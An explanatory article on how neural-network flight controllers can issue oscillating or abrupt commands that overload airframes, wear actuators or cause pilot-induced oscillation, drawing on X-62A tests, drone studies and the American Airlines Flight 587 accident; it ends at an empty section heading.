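# Unsafe commands from learned flight controllers

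## Learned controllers in an aircraft's control system

A learned flight controller is a neural network that commands an aircraft's motion or its control surfaces. It learns, usually in a simulator, which command to give for each measured state of the aircraft. A conventional autopilot does the same job with equations that an engineer wrote and tuned, and a reviewer can check them term by term. A trained network cannot be reviewed this way because its thousands of parameters have no individual meaning. The network may fly well and still issue commands that oscillate, jump or come at the wrong time. Such commands can overload the airframe, wear out the actuators that move the control surfaces, or make the aircraft hard to handle.

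Flights of learned controllers on full-size aircraft are still experiments with a pilot aboard. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 12 flight tests between 1 and 16 December 2022 in which AI agents piloted the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 fighter. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the same aircraft later made 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights, which the Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* dates to April 2026. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was also flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, converted under a programme named VENOM. "AI agent" is a broader term than "learned controller", and the announcement does not describe how the developers trained the agent. Published accounts of small-drone flights are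 much more detailed. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Bøhn, Coates and colleagues, 2021) describes flights of a trained network on a 3.8 kg fixed-wing drone over two days in September 2021.

### The path of a command through the X-62A

The US Air Force Test Pilot School uses the X-62A, also known as VISTA, to imitate other aircraft and test new control laws. When a neural network flies it, gyros, accelerometers and air-data probes measure the aircraft's rotation, acceleration and airspeed. Lockheed Martin's System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS) passes these measurements to the network, which returns a few numbers as commands. In the simulated X-62A of *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), these are a throttle lever setting, a roll rate and a load factor. Load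 factor is lift divided by weight, stated in g. Level flight takes 1 g, and a level turn at 60 degrees of bank takes 2 g.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the commands then move the aircraft. SACS converts the load-factor command into a pitch rate, the speed at which the nose swings up or down. The roll-rate command needs no conversion. Lower layers of the control system calculate the elevator, aileron and rudder angles needed to produce both rates, and the actuators move the surfaces to those angles. The aircraft rotates, the wing meets the air at a new angle, the lift changes, and the sensors measure the result for the next cycle.

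A human pilot supplied the commands in those flights, so they demonstrate the interface but not how a network would use it. Sources also differ on what the AI agents of 2022 commanded. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) lists their controls as stick, rudder and throttle. This difference matters less than it seems, because an F-16's stick is not directly linked to the control surfaces either. The airframe has relaxed static stability, so it does not return to steady flight unaided after a disturbance, and a flight control computer has to keep it flyable. Search calls the pilot's input to that computer a "request", and on either account the agent's output was also a request.

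This arrangement gives the airframe considerable protection from the network. According to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022), the X-62A's simulation system, which carries out the experimental commands, runs alongside the original flight control computer and does not replace it. Either the safety pilot or the aircraft itself can disconnect the experiment, and The Air Current reports that the automatic disconnections, known as safety trips, cover more than 200 limits. Already in 2001, Thurling and Landers's *VISTA* listed the simulation computers of the time as not critical to flight safety, so engineers could reprogram them with little paperwork and have the aircraft ready to fly within an hour.

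### Gain, lag and limit cycles

The network, the lower layers, the actuators and the airframe form a feedback loop, which can sustain an oscillation that nobody commanded. Control engineers explain this with gain and phase lag. Gain is the ratio of output size to input size, so a controller that moves the elevator two degrees for each degree of pitch error has a gain of two. Phase lag is how far the output trails an oscillating input, measured in degrees of a cycle.

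The load factor of the X-62A gives an example. Singletary and colleagues model the way in which the actual load factor N follows the commanded load factor u as

dN/dt = (u − N) / τ

where τ is a time constant in seconds. If u is a sine wave of frequency f, N trails it by arctan(2πfτ). Take τ as 0.25 seconds, purely for illustration. A command that completes one cycle every two seconds then suffers a lag of 38 degrees, and one that completes two cycles a second suffers 72 degrees. Pure delay in computing or transmission adds to this. A delay of T seconds costs 360fT degrees, so 60 milliseconds cost another 43 degrees at two cycles a second.

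At the frequency where the lag around the loop reaches 180 degrees, each correction arrives half a cycle late and reinforces the error. If the gain around the loop is above one at that frequency, the oscillation grows. Often an actuator then reaches its maximum speed or angle, and the oscillation settles into a limit cycle, a self-sustained oscillation of constant size.

In a real aircraft, the load factor N can exceed a capped command, although in the equation it cannot. When Singletary and colleagues limited the command to between 0.2 and 4 g in flight and the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured load factor still exceeded the cap by fractions of a g. They attributed this to the actuator dynamics between the command and the aircraft.

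### How far down the chain the network reaches

A designer can also place the network lower in the control system, where it sets the angle of each control surface or the thrust of each motor. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, measured how that choice affects a quadrotor. They trained three kinds of network that had the same structure and inputs and differed only in the commands they produced. The first commanded a velocity and a turning rate. The second commanded total thrust and body rates (the speeds of rotation about the drone's three axes) and left a conventional inner controller to drive the rotors. The third commanded the thrust of each rotor directly.

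The team tested ten networks of each kind in the simulator used to train them, then ten of each in a more accurate simulator with a 20-millisecond delay. For the second test, they trained on randomly varied masses, inertias and drag so that the networks would tolerate some mismatch. Finally, they flew a real quadrotor, whose radio link added a 60-millisecond delay. The table gives average position errors in centimetres, first for hovering and then for a racing course. In the two simulators, this was the fastest course.

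| Network's command | Training simulator | More accurate simulator, with delay | Real quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 7.0 / 197.9 | 6.7 / 176.7 | 6.2 / 200.8 |
| Thrust and body rates | 0.6 / 12.3 | 0.6 / 14.9 | 4.4 / 53.0 |
| Thrust of each rotor | 1.0 / 9.2 | 11.3 / crash | not flown |

"Crash" means that at least one of the ten networks crashed. Direct rotor control was the most accurate on the fastest course when the simulator matched the training exactly, but it was the first to fail when the two differed. The team could not fly it on the real drone because it was too sensitive to delay. The networks that commanded body rates flew at over 45 km/h and pulled up to 3 g. They were probably more tolerant because the inner controller stabilises the drone from its own inertial sensor without waiting for the network.

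Learning is probably not the main cause of those crashes. A conventional optimising controller that set rotor thrusts directly also crashed on two racing courses in the second simulator, while its counterpart that commanded thrust and body rates finished every course. *OmniDrones* (2023), which presents a simulation platform for training drone controllers, reports that direct rotor commands and rate commands performed best of four options, consistent with the first column. That result covers only performance in simulation and should not be read as a recommendation for flight.

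No comparison as clean is available for fixed-wing aircraft, though both arrangements exist. Search considers direct command of the surfaces unlikely to succeed on high-performance aircraft. Bøhn and colleagues used direct command successfully on a drone that cruises at 18 metres per second. Their network set the angles of two elevons, which act as both elevator and ailerons, 50 times a second. In the first flights the drone oscillated so badly in pitch that the team had to halve the network's outputs to keep it in the air. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) applies the same idea to a simulated Cessna Citation business jet with ideal sensors. Its network commands the elevator, ailerons and rudder 100 times a second.

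There is much less protection at this level. On the drone, the network's last stage bounded its output, the elevons could move at most 30 degrees either way, and an electronic switch let the pilot return control to a standard autopilot or fly by hand. The pilot also handled take-off and landing. Nothing between the network and the elevon motors checked whether a deflection suited the airspeed. The simulated Citation has limits on surface travel and keeps its existing yaw damper, which suppresses side-to-side swinging of the nose. By comparison, if the X-62A's network sends a bad command, proven control laws are still responsible for stabilising the airframe.

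### Training, and what happens to the network afterwards

Reinforcement learning trains a network by scoring its actions. At each time step, a simulator supplies a state, such as the aircraft's attitude, rotation and speed. The network outputs an action, which is the command, and the simulator computes the next state. A reward function scores each step. When Bøhn and colleagues trained a drone controller, for instance, a step earned 0.5 points if the roll angle was within 3 degrees of its target, another 0.5 if the pitch angle was within 3 degrees of its target, and 0.167 for each of the two angles changing slower than 4.3 degrees per second. The mapping from state to action is called the policy. Training adjusts the network's parameters to maximize the expected total reward, G = Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ), where R is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, and γ is a number below one that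 makes later rewards count for less. Training uses a simulator because early policies are bad and a simulated crash does no damage.

Developers can then freeze the parameters before flight, as did Bøhn and colleagues, who also switched off the random variation in the network's commands used during training, so that the same inputs always gave the same command. With the parameters frozen, the function that engineers test on the ground is the same one that flies the aircraft. The controller could still respond to how the particular aircraft was behaving that day, because the network received its last ten sets of measurements at every step.

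An adaptive network keeps changing its parameters in flight, so it may compensate for damage or a jammed control surface that no simulator included. NASA flew a network with this aim on a modified F-15 from 2006 to 2008. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) explains that fast learning reduces the error quickly but amounts to high gain, which can drive actuators to their limits and excite motions of the aircraft that the designer's model leaves out. Such a controller is also harder to approve, because its parameters an hour into a flight may be ones that nobody has tested.

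### Loads, the flight envelope and the context of a command

Each aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speed, altitude, attitude and load factor in which it is cleared to fly. Its structure must carry limit load, the largest load that engineers expect in service, without harmful permanent deformation. It must also carry ultimate load, normally 1.5 times limit load, briefly without breaking. Loads between the two may permanently deform the aircraft.

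Whether a command crosses these thresholds depends on the situation in which the aircraft receives it. With the wings level and the nose near the horizon, the flight model of Singletary and colleagues reduces to

N = 1 + Vq / g

where V is the airspeed, q the pitch rate in radians per second and g the acceleration of gravity. Consider a steady pitch-rate command of 12 degrees per second, or 0.21 radians per second, on an airframe whose limit load corresponds to 6 g. At 150 metres per second the command produces 4.2 g, which is an ordinary hard pull. At 300 metres per second the identical command produces 7.4 g. That is past limit load, though short of the 9 g at which the structure could break. It is also outside the range of +6.8 to −2.44 g that Thurling and Landers gave for flight with the X-62A's simulation system engaged. Commands to a surface are more sensitive still, because the air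 force on a deflected elevator grows with the square of the airspeed.

A network that commands load factor avoids this problem, since 4 g is the same load at any speed, but it has another at low airspeed. The maximum lift a wing can produce also grows with the square of airspeed, so an aircraft needs about twice its stalling speed to reach 4 g. At one and a half times its stalling speed it can reach only 2.25 g, and a 4 g command will stall the wing unless a lower layer intervenes.

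The effect of a command also depends on how long it lasts. If the load factor follows its command with the 0.25-second time constant used earlier, the 7.4 g command has to last for most of a second to have nearly its full effect. If it lasted only a tenth of a second, starting from level flight, the load factor would rise to about 3.1 g and then fall back.

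## How oscillating and abrupt commands affect loads and handling

A command that keeps changing direction can load an aircraft more heavily than a larger command that holds steady. The airframe responds the same way to a control-surface movement whether a pilot, a faulty amplifier or a neural network causes it. Nearly all the evidence on loads comes from aircraft flown by people or conventional computers, or from test rigs and models of such aircraft. Bøhn et al. and Kaufmann et al. flew real drones with learned controllers, but neither team published measurements of stresses or bending loads in the airframe. Teams that test AI agents on larger aircraft may have unreleased measurements of this kind.

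### Why a well-timed reversal is worse than one large input

The rudder is the clearest example. When it swings left, the air pushes the fin to the right almost at once and bends it at its root. The fin is far behind the centre of gravity, so the same force turns the nose to the left. Momentum carries the aircraft along its old path for a while, so the air now meets it from the right. Sideslip is the angle between the nose and the direction of travel. It pushes the fin back to the left, as wind turns a weathervane, and this opposes the rudder's force. If the rudder stays where it is, the aircraft swings past the angle at which the two forces balance, comes back, and settles after a few swings.

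If the rudder reverses at the far end of the first swing, the two forces stop opposing each other. Both now push the fin to the left. They also send the aircraft into a larger swing the other way. The standard equation for a damped oscillation describes this:

x″ + 2ζωx′ + ω²x = ω²u

Here x is the sideslip, u is the rudder deflection, ω is the natural frequency of the swing in radians per second, and ζ is the damping ratio. Each prime marks a rate of change. Both x and u are scaled so that holding the rudder at 1 eventually produces a sideslip of 1. With ζ = 0.1, a free swing shrinks by nearly half each cycle. If we ignore the fuselage, the sideways force on the fin at the end of a swing is roughly proportional to u − x. The table shows what happens when the rudder goes to full deflection and then reverses at the end of every swing. Forces are multiples of the force from the first deflection.

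| Rudder movement | Force on the fin just afterwards | Size of the swing that follows |
|---|---|---|
| First full deflection | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| First reversal | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Second reversal | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Third reversal | 4.9 | 4.6 |

A single deflection of twice the size would put a force of only 2.0 on the fin. The reversals produce a larger force because of their timing. If the first reversal came half a cycle later, when the aircraft had swung back, the force would be 1.5 instead of 2.7.

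A smooth oscillation builds up in the same way. If u is a sine wave of size 1 at the natural frequency, then after n cycles the swing has grown to about

(1 − e^(−2πζn)) / 2ζ

With ζ = 0.1, this gives a swing of 2.3 after one cycle and 3.6 after two, and the swing cannot exceed 1/(2ζ) = 5. This buildup is called resonance, and it is much weaker away from the natural frequency. A sine wave of the same amplitude produces a swing of 1.3 at half the natural frequency and 0.3 at twice the natural frequency.

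Moving the elevator starts a similar sequence, but the wing takes much of the load. The force on the tail rotates the aircraft, the wing meets the air at a steeper angle, and the extra lift bends the wing upwards.

### American Airlines Flight 587

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, lost its tail fin a minute and a half after taking off from New York's Kennedy airport. All 260 people aboard and five on the ground died. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the rudder movements behind the accident in its report *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004).

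The aircraft was climbing at about 240 knots through the wake of a Boeing 747. In the NTSB's simulation, the wake alone changed the bank angle by 10 degrees and produced less than 2.5 degrees of sideslip. The first officer turned the control wheel hard and, within six and a half seconds, pushed the pedals right, left, right, left and right again. The rudder stood at between 10 and 11 degrees at three moments for which the NTSB gives figures, but the sideslip kept growing. It was about 4 degrees to the left after the first reversal, 7 degrees to the left 3.6 seconds later, and between 11 and 12 degrees to the right 1.6 seconds after that, when the fin broke. Each time, the rudder and the sideslip were on the same side, so their forces on the fin added up.

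By then the bending load at the root of the fin was more than twice the limit load. *Yaw Maneuver Conditions* (2022), the design rule the US Federal Aviation Administration later issued in response, gives a range of 1.83 to 2.14 times limit load. Certification required the fin to survive only 1.5 times limit load, so the fin was stronger than required.

Tests support this. The part that broke first was a lug, a composite fitting with a hole for the bolt that holds the fin to the fuselage. Its limit load in the design case of a sideways gust was 475 kilonewtons, and its ultimate load was 712. The NTSB loaded three similar lugs at an Airbus plant, and they cracked, broke or suffered serious damage at 907, 893 and 953 kilonewtons. Two of the lugs already had hidden damage and came from another aircraft that had been through rudder reversals.

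The sideslip and rudder angles were reconstructed, because the flight recorder did not store sideslip and stored only a smoothed rudder signal, twice a second. A recorder that samples twice a second cannot capture an oscillation faster than one cycle a second. A learned controller may issue 50 or 100 commands a second, so investigators of an accident involving one would need much faster recordings.

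AIN (2007), an aviation news outlet, reported that the NTSB named the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive" pedal inputs as the cause, and listed the design of the rudder system and the airline's training as contributing factors. The role of training is also relevant to learned controllers. A captain told the NTSB that on an earlier flight the same first officer had worked the pedals rapidly after meeting a wake. When the captain objected, the first officer insisted that the airline's training programme had directed him to use the rudder that way.

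### The rule on rudder reversals

The FAA lists five events in which pilots reversed the rudder of a large aircraft, and only one of them, Flight 587, ended in catastrophe.

| Event | Rudder reversals | Highest load, as a multiple of limit load |
|---|---|---|
| Interflug, Moscow, 1991 | several | 1.55 |
| American Airlines 903, Florida, 1997 | 8 | 1.53 |
| American Airlines 587, New York, 2001 | 4 | 1.83 to 2.14 |
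| Provincial Airlines, Newfoundland, 2005 | 1 | below 1 |
| Air Canada 190, Washington State, 2008 | 4 | 1.29 |

The number of reversals does not reliably predict the load. Eight reversals on Flight 903 produced a smaller load than four on Flight 587, and four on the Air Canada flight produced a smaller load still. The events also differed in aircraft type, airspeed, and the timing of the reversals. On the Interflug aircraft and Flight 903, the load exceeded 1.5 times limit load, and the fins survived only because they were stronger than the standard required.

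The older standard covered a single full rudder input. Under a rule in force since January 2023, the manufacturer of a new transport aircraft with a powered rudder must show that the structure can withstand a full pedal input followed by three full reversals and a return to neutral. Each reversal is made at the moment of greatest sideslip. Because such sequences are rare, the FAA treats the resulting load as an ultimate load and does not apply the usual safety factor of 1.5. The structure may deform permanently, provided the aircraft can continue flying and land.

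The choice of three reversals came from manufacturers' data, in which the maximum sideslip hardly increases after the third. The equation above gives the same result if the damping ratio is about 0.2, since three reversals then bring the swing to 92% of its eventual maximum. At a ratio of 0.1, they bring it to only 72%, so a designer needs to check whether three reversals are enough for a less damped aircraft.

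Airbus and Textron Aviation wanted the rule to require only one reversal. They argued that reversals are rare, that the Flight 587 aircraft was unusual and that better training would do more good. The FAA replied that many pilots it surveyed did not know they should avoid reversals, even after specific training. It also rejected Airbus's proposal to let manufacturers comply by installing a pilot warning, because reversals happen in startling conditions under high workload. It expected most manufacturers to comply through control laws, which are software that limits how the rudder responds to the pedals.

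An aircraft that meets this rule would probably also survive most rudder commands a network could give at the frequency of the yaw swing. But according to FAA guidance, the rule covers loads from a pilot's rudder commands, which automatic systems such as a yaw damper may add to. It was not written for a network that moves several surfaces at once, or one whose commands oscillate fast enough to shake the structure. It also does not apply to older airliners, fighters or small drones.

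### When the structure joins the control loop

Besides swinging as a whole, an airframe vibrates in structural modes, each with its own shape and frequency. In one mode the wingtips move up and down together, and in another the fuselage bends. These modes often have very little damping. With an illustrative damping ratio of ζ = 0.02, the amplification can reach at most 25. It takes more cycles to build up than before, but the cycles are short. If a control surface oscillates at the frequency of a 5 Hz mode with this damping, the amplification reaches almost 18 in ten cycles, or two seconds.

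Long, slender, light aircraft are more prone to structural vibration. Sachs, Carl and Thielecke explain in *Monitoring of Oscillatory Failure Cases for the Reduction of Structural Loads* that the frequencies at which the structure vibrates are closer to those of the aircraft's overall motion in such designs. An ordinary manoeuvre, a gust or a control system can then set the structure vibrating.

The controller may also respond to the vibration. A gyro mounted on a bending fuselage measures the local rotation caused by the bending as well as the rotation of the whole aircraft. The controller treats both as rotation of the aircraft and moves the elevator to correct it. The elevator's force bends the fuselage again, and the changing shape alters the airflow, which adds further forces. Engineers call this feedback between structure, airflow and control system aeroservoelastic coupling. As with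 the slower oscillations described earlier, whether the vibration grows or dies out depends on the gain and phase lag around the loop.

The usual remedy is a notch filter, which removes a narrow band of frequencies from the signal between the sensors and the surfaces. A common form has the transfer function

H(s) = (s² + 2ζ₁ωs + ω²) / (s² + 2ζ₂ωs + ω²)

where s is the variable with which control engineers describe frequency response and ω is now the frequency of the mode. At that frequency the filter multiplies the signal by ζ₁/ζ₂. With ζ₁ = 0.05 and ζ₂ = 0.5, it passes a tenth of the vibration. The price is phase lag at lower frequencies, where the controller has to fly the aircraft. A notch of this kind at 5 Hz adds 11 degrees of lag at 1 Hz and 30 degrees at 2.5 Hz. A narrower notch costs less, but the frequency of a mode shifts as the aircraft burns fuel or drops stores, and a narrow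 notch may then miss it.

A notch filter is useful for a learned controller only if the engineers know which structural modes to filter out. A simulator that treats the airframe as rigid has no structural modes, so a network trained in it gets no penalty for exciting them. Adding the filter only after training also introduces lag into the control loop that the network did not train with.

### Oscillatory failure cases

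Airbus and its research partners use the term "oscillatory failure case" for a fault that makes a control surface oscillate. A spurious signal inside the loop that positions the surface moves it back and forth without a corresponding command from the flight control computer. Keijzer, Engelbrecht and colleagues (2023) warn in *A sliding mode observer approach to oscillatory fault detection in commercial aircraft* that such oscillations can cause structural loads that the aircraft was not designed for.

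Sachs and colleagues list many faults that can start an oscillation, including broken wires, worn linkages with free play, faulty amplifiers and excessive delay. They examined delay on a test rig with real aileron actuators from an Airbus A340. The actuator loop normally samples its signals every 10 milliseconds and has a delay of 2 milliseconds. It stayed stable up to sampling intervals of about 40 milliseconds and delays of about 10 milliseconds.

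Sachs and colleagues also describe how Airbus decides how much oscillation is acceptable. Engineers use a model of the flexible aircraft to calculate the load at many points in the structure when a surface oscillates by one degree. They repeat this for each frequency, for several speeds and altitudes, and for different amounts of fuel. The allowable angle at a frequency f is

φ(f) = the smallest value of Lᵢ / Hᵢ(f)

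where Lᵢ is the limit load at point i and Hᵢ(f) the load there for each degree of oscillation. Suppose a one-degree oscillation produces 5% of limit load at the worst point at most frequencies, but 25% at the frequency of a wing mode. The allowable angle then falls from 20 degrees to 4. An oscillation that is harmless at one frequency can break a limit at another, which a single cap on surface travel does not take into account.

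The aircraft needs a monitor that detects oscillations before they exceed these angles. *Oscillatory Failure Case detection for new generation Airbus aircraft* explains that if the monitor cannot detect and stop an oscillation of a given size, designers have to include it in the loads that the structure must carry. Better detection therefore allows a lighter structure. According to that paper, detection must happen "in a short delay". By the resonance formula, with a damping ratio of 0.1, an oscillation at the worst frequency reaches more than 70% of its ceiling after two cycles, so a monitor that takes ten cycles to detect it misses nearly all the build-up. The flight control computer of the Airbus A380 contains a detector based on a model of the actuator, according to *A model-based technique for early and robust detection of oscillatory failure case*.

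Sachs and colleagues tested a detector of this kind on their rig. It calculates where the actuator should be and raises an alarm when the measured position differs by more than a threshold. At frequencies from 0.1 to 10 Hz, it detected smaller oscillations than the A340's existing monitor could. The actuator was real, but the structural loads came from a computer model, not from flight measurements.

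A detector like this would probably not help much with an oscillating network. It detects movement that the command does not explain, and the researchers designed it not to trigger on rapid commands. If a network commands the oscillation and a healthy actuator follows it, the measured and calculated positions agree and the detector does not trigger. The allowable angles would still apply, because the oscillation puts the same loads on the structure whether or not it was commanded. A monitor for a learned controller could use the same limits, but it would have to check the commands themselves.

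### Fatigue, heat and wear

Oscillations far too small to break anything at once can still shorten the life of the structure. Each cycle of stress lengthens tiny cracks, and engineers estimate the total damage with Miner's rule:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of cycles a part has undergone at one stress amplitude, and N₁ is the number at which it would fail under that amplitude alone. The remaining terms are defined the same way for other amplitudes. The rule predicts failure when D reaches 1. This is only an estimate, since the rule ignores the order of the loads, and real parts can fail well before or after that point.

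The number of cycles a part can withstand, N, falls steeply as the stress rises. For many metals, N is roughly proportional to 1/Sᵐ, where S is the stress amplitude and m depends on the material and the shape of the part. Suppose m is 5 and a part can withstand 10 million cycles at a certain small amplitude. An oscillation at 5 Hz produces 18,000 cycles an hour, so the part would last about 556 hours at that amplitude. Doubling the amplitude would reduce this to 17 hours. If the oscillation hit a resonance that multiplied the original stress by 3.6, the part would last 55 minutes.

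Operators usually express the life of an airframe in flight hours, which assumes that each hour contains a typical mix of gusts and manoeuvres. Constantly oscillating commands from a network break this assumption without bringing the airframe near its limit load, so a display of peak g would give no warning. Sachs and colleagues list reduced fatigue life among the effects of oscillatory failures but give no measured figure. The hours calculated here are illustrative and do not describe any particular aircraft.

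Oscillating commands also wear the actuators. A control surface that oscillates by 1 degree either way at 5 Hz travels 20 degrees every second, or 72,000 degrees an hour, mostly over the same short stretch of seals, bearings and gears. This wear creates free play between the actuator and the surface. Free play can itself start an oscillation, which adds to the wear.

In an electric actuator, the heat in the motor's windings grows with the square of the current, and the current grows with the torque. If most of the torque goes into accelerating the control surface back and forth, the torque rises with the square of the frequency, so doubling the frequency at the same amplitude produces 16 times as much heat. The increase is smaller if most of the torque goes into holding the surface against the air. In either case, the motor may overheat while the aircraft barely moves, because the airframe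 is too heavy to follow the fastest oscillations.

An actuator also has a maximum speed. A command that oscillates 5 degrees either way at 2 Hz requires 63 degrees a second at its fastest point. An actuator limited to 20 degrees a second moves back and forth constantly at that speed and covers only 2.5 degrees either way, half of what the controller commanded. It also lags further behind the command. Engineers call this rate saturation. While it lasts, the actuator can't move any faster to counter a gust, and commands to counter the gust merge with the oscillation.

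### Pilot-induced oscillation

Badly timed commands can make an aircraft difficult or impossible to control, as well as damage its structure. This control problem has long been known with human pilots. In a pilot-induced oscillation, the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's response and sustain the motion they should stop. Too much gain or phase lag in the loop of pilot and aircraft is enough to cause this, even if nobody is careless.

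Flight 587 had both. At high speed, pilots normally roll an airliner with the ailerons. The rudder rolls it only indirectly, by first swinging the nose, so the roll follows the pedals with a considerable phase lag. The FAA notes that the aircraft can keep rolling and yawing one way after the pilot reverses the rudder, which may confuse the pilot into reversing it again. The pedals were also unusually sensitive. AVweb's *…And Sensitive Points About Sensitivity…* quotes a report in which an analyst named Hess put their sensitivity at that speed at seven times that of a Boeing 767 and ten times that of earlier A300 models. He called this a "plausible candidate" for a property that encourages pilot-induced oscillation, which is a weaker claim than saying it caused the accident.

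A 1997 study by the US National Research Council, which the NTSB summarises, found that oscillation requires both a susceptible control system and a trigger that raises the pilot's gain, or how strongly the pilot reacts to each error. Turbulence, the threat of a collision or a sudden change in how the aircraft responds can be a trigger. At the higher gain, a control loop that was stable with gentle corrections starts to oscillate.

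Engineers sort pilot-induced oscillations into three categories:

- In Category I, the pilot and the aircraft both respond roughly in proportion to their inputs. Excessive gain or lag causes the oscillation.
- In Category II, an actuator reaches its maximum speed or angle. The extra lag makes the oscillation harder to stop once it has grown large.
- In Category III, the response of the aircraft or the behaviour of the pilot changes abruptly, for example when the control system switches mode. Corrections that worked a moment earlier are now too strong or too late.

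The National Research Council similarly advises designers to make the response predictable and proportional to the input, keep the actuators from reaching their limits even in severe turbulence, and use as few modes as possible.

### When a network replaces the pilot

Categories I and II apply to a network with little change. Engineers can measure a network's gain by varying its inputs slightly, one at a time. Delay and saturated actuators affect a network the same way they affect a human pilot.

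In Category III, the abrupt change can happen inside a learned controller while the aircraft's own response stays the same, because a trained network has no fixed gain. A small change in pitch rate may hardly affect the network's command in one state of the aircraft and change it a great deal in another. This resembles the rise in a startled pilot's gain, but engineers can reproduce it on the ground if the network's parameters are frozen and they find the state in which it occurs.

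A network can also oscillate its commands much faster than a pilot can. Human reaction time and muscles limit a pilot to a few cycles a second. A network can oscillate at up to half its command rate, or 25 cycles a second on the drone of Bøhn and colleagues and 50 in the simulated Citation. The actuators and airframe suppress much of this oscillation, but a network can still excite structural modes that a pilot cannot, so experience with pilots understates this part of the risk.

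Pilots can stop many oscillations by letting go of the controls or holding them still. The aircraft then settles if it is stable by itself. A network does this only if its training happened to produce that response, and on an aircraft like the F-16, the lower layers of the control system must keep the airframe stable while the network holds its commands still.

Test pilots look for susceptible aircraft with capture tasks, in which they move quickly to a new pitch angle or heading and stop there, and with fine tracking tasks, in which they follow a target closely. Engineers could give a network the same tasks, but a test programme can miss a dangerous combination if none of its tasks call for it. In the Flight 587 investigation, the NTSB noted that the FAA's test guide suggested small heading changes to evaluate the rudder, but that its fine tracking tasks and its upset and collision-avoidance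 manoeuvres did not involve the rudder.

When a network sits between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces, it becomes part of the aircraft the pilot has to control. The pilot and the network then both correct the same motion, each with its own lag. A pilot who has learned how the aircraft responds to small stick movements may find that it responds quite differently to large ones, or to the same ones at another speed. A low average tracking error in simulation does not rule out these problems, because the simulator contains no pilot who reacts to the network's behaviour.

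## Why trained networks produce oscillating commands

Reinforcement learning commonly produces oscillating commands, in aircraft and in other machines. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) describes high-frequency oscillation as characteristic of the method. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as an obstacle to using trained networks on physical robots. The causes include the reward, how sharply the trained network's commands change with its inputs, the simulator, and the way the algorithm explores. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, and much of it from robots that do not fly.

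### Rewards that favour full deflection

A reward that depends only on how closely the aircraft follows its target does not penalize control effort. The fastest way to turn the nose through 10 degrees is then to accelerate it as hard as the controls allow for half the angle and brake it equally hard for the other half. With controls that can produce 40 degrees per second squared, this takes one second. A gentler controller that uses half the acceleration takes 1.4 seconds and earns less reward. Engineers call a controller that uses only the two extremes a bang-bang controller.

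Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, use optimal control theory to explain why the extremes beat everything in between. They consider systems of the form

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a

where s is the state and a is the command, which can range from −1 to 1. The function f describes how the system moves by itself, and g how strongly the command acts on it. By a result known as Pontryagin's maximum principle, the best command at each moment is the one that maximizes

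r(s) − c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)a)

Here r is the reward for the state, c is the penalty for the command, and p measures how much a small change in the state changes the total reward over the rest of the flight. Without a penalty, a appears only in the term p·g(s)a, which is linear in a, so the best command is 1 when p·g(s) is positive and −1 when it is negative. A penalty proportional to the size of the command adds zero as a third option. With a penalty proportional to a², the best command can be anywhere between the limits.

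When p·g(s) stays at zero, this condition does not determine the command at all. A reward with a tolerance band leaves the network similar freedom. For example, the reward that Bøhn and colleagues used gives the full score for pitch even if the nose oscillates once a second by 0.6 degrees either side of its target. It also gives the full score for pitch if the elevator oscillates rapidly but barely moves the airframe. By itself, this reward gives a network no reason to avoid either oscillation.

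To test how far the theory applies to learning, Seyde and colleagues replaced the usual policy in standard simulated tasks, such as running and balancing, with one that could output only the two extremes. In most tasks it did about as well as the original, with four training algorithms. The ordinary policies could output any value in the range, but they often settled at the extremes too. One task, in which a cart swings up a pole and balances it, did penalize control effort. There the ordinary policy used extreme commands for the swing and small ones for balancing.

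Later measurements show that the outcome depends on the algorithm as well as the reward. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, for a simulated humanoid in a maze, 0.7% of command components were beyond 95% of the limit with one algorithm and 92.3% with another.

A controller can also use full deflection without oscillating, since the 10-degree turn needs only one reversal. According to *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026), a widely used algorithm easily reached the limits on a bang-bang task but had difficulty timing the switch between them. If the switch comes late, the nose overshoots and needs another large correction the other way. *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) warns that a reward for progress alone may make a vehicle's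 controller switch rapidly between its limits. Such switching wears the equipment and excites motions that the simulator does not reproduce well.

Removing a penalty shows its effect most directly. *Athena-WBC* (2026) took the smoothness penalties out of the reward for its humanoid controller. The controller then followed unfamiliar motions more successfully, but its commands contained more high-frequency energy than the baseline's in 4,309 of 4,319 test clips.

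Developers have a reason to leave such penalties out, at least early in training. Seyde and colleagues found that, in tasks where rewards are rare, a penalty could stop an ordinary policy from exploring, so it never found the reward. In *World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation* (2025), a simulated humanoid responded to a simple penalty by hardly moving. But in *Growing Q-Networks* (2024), Seyde, Werner and colleagues obtained smoother commands with little loss of performance.

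### Networks that amplify small differences

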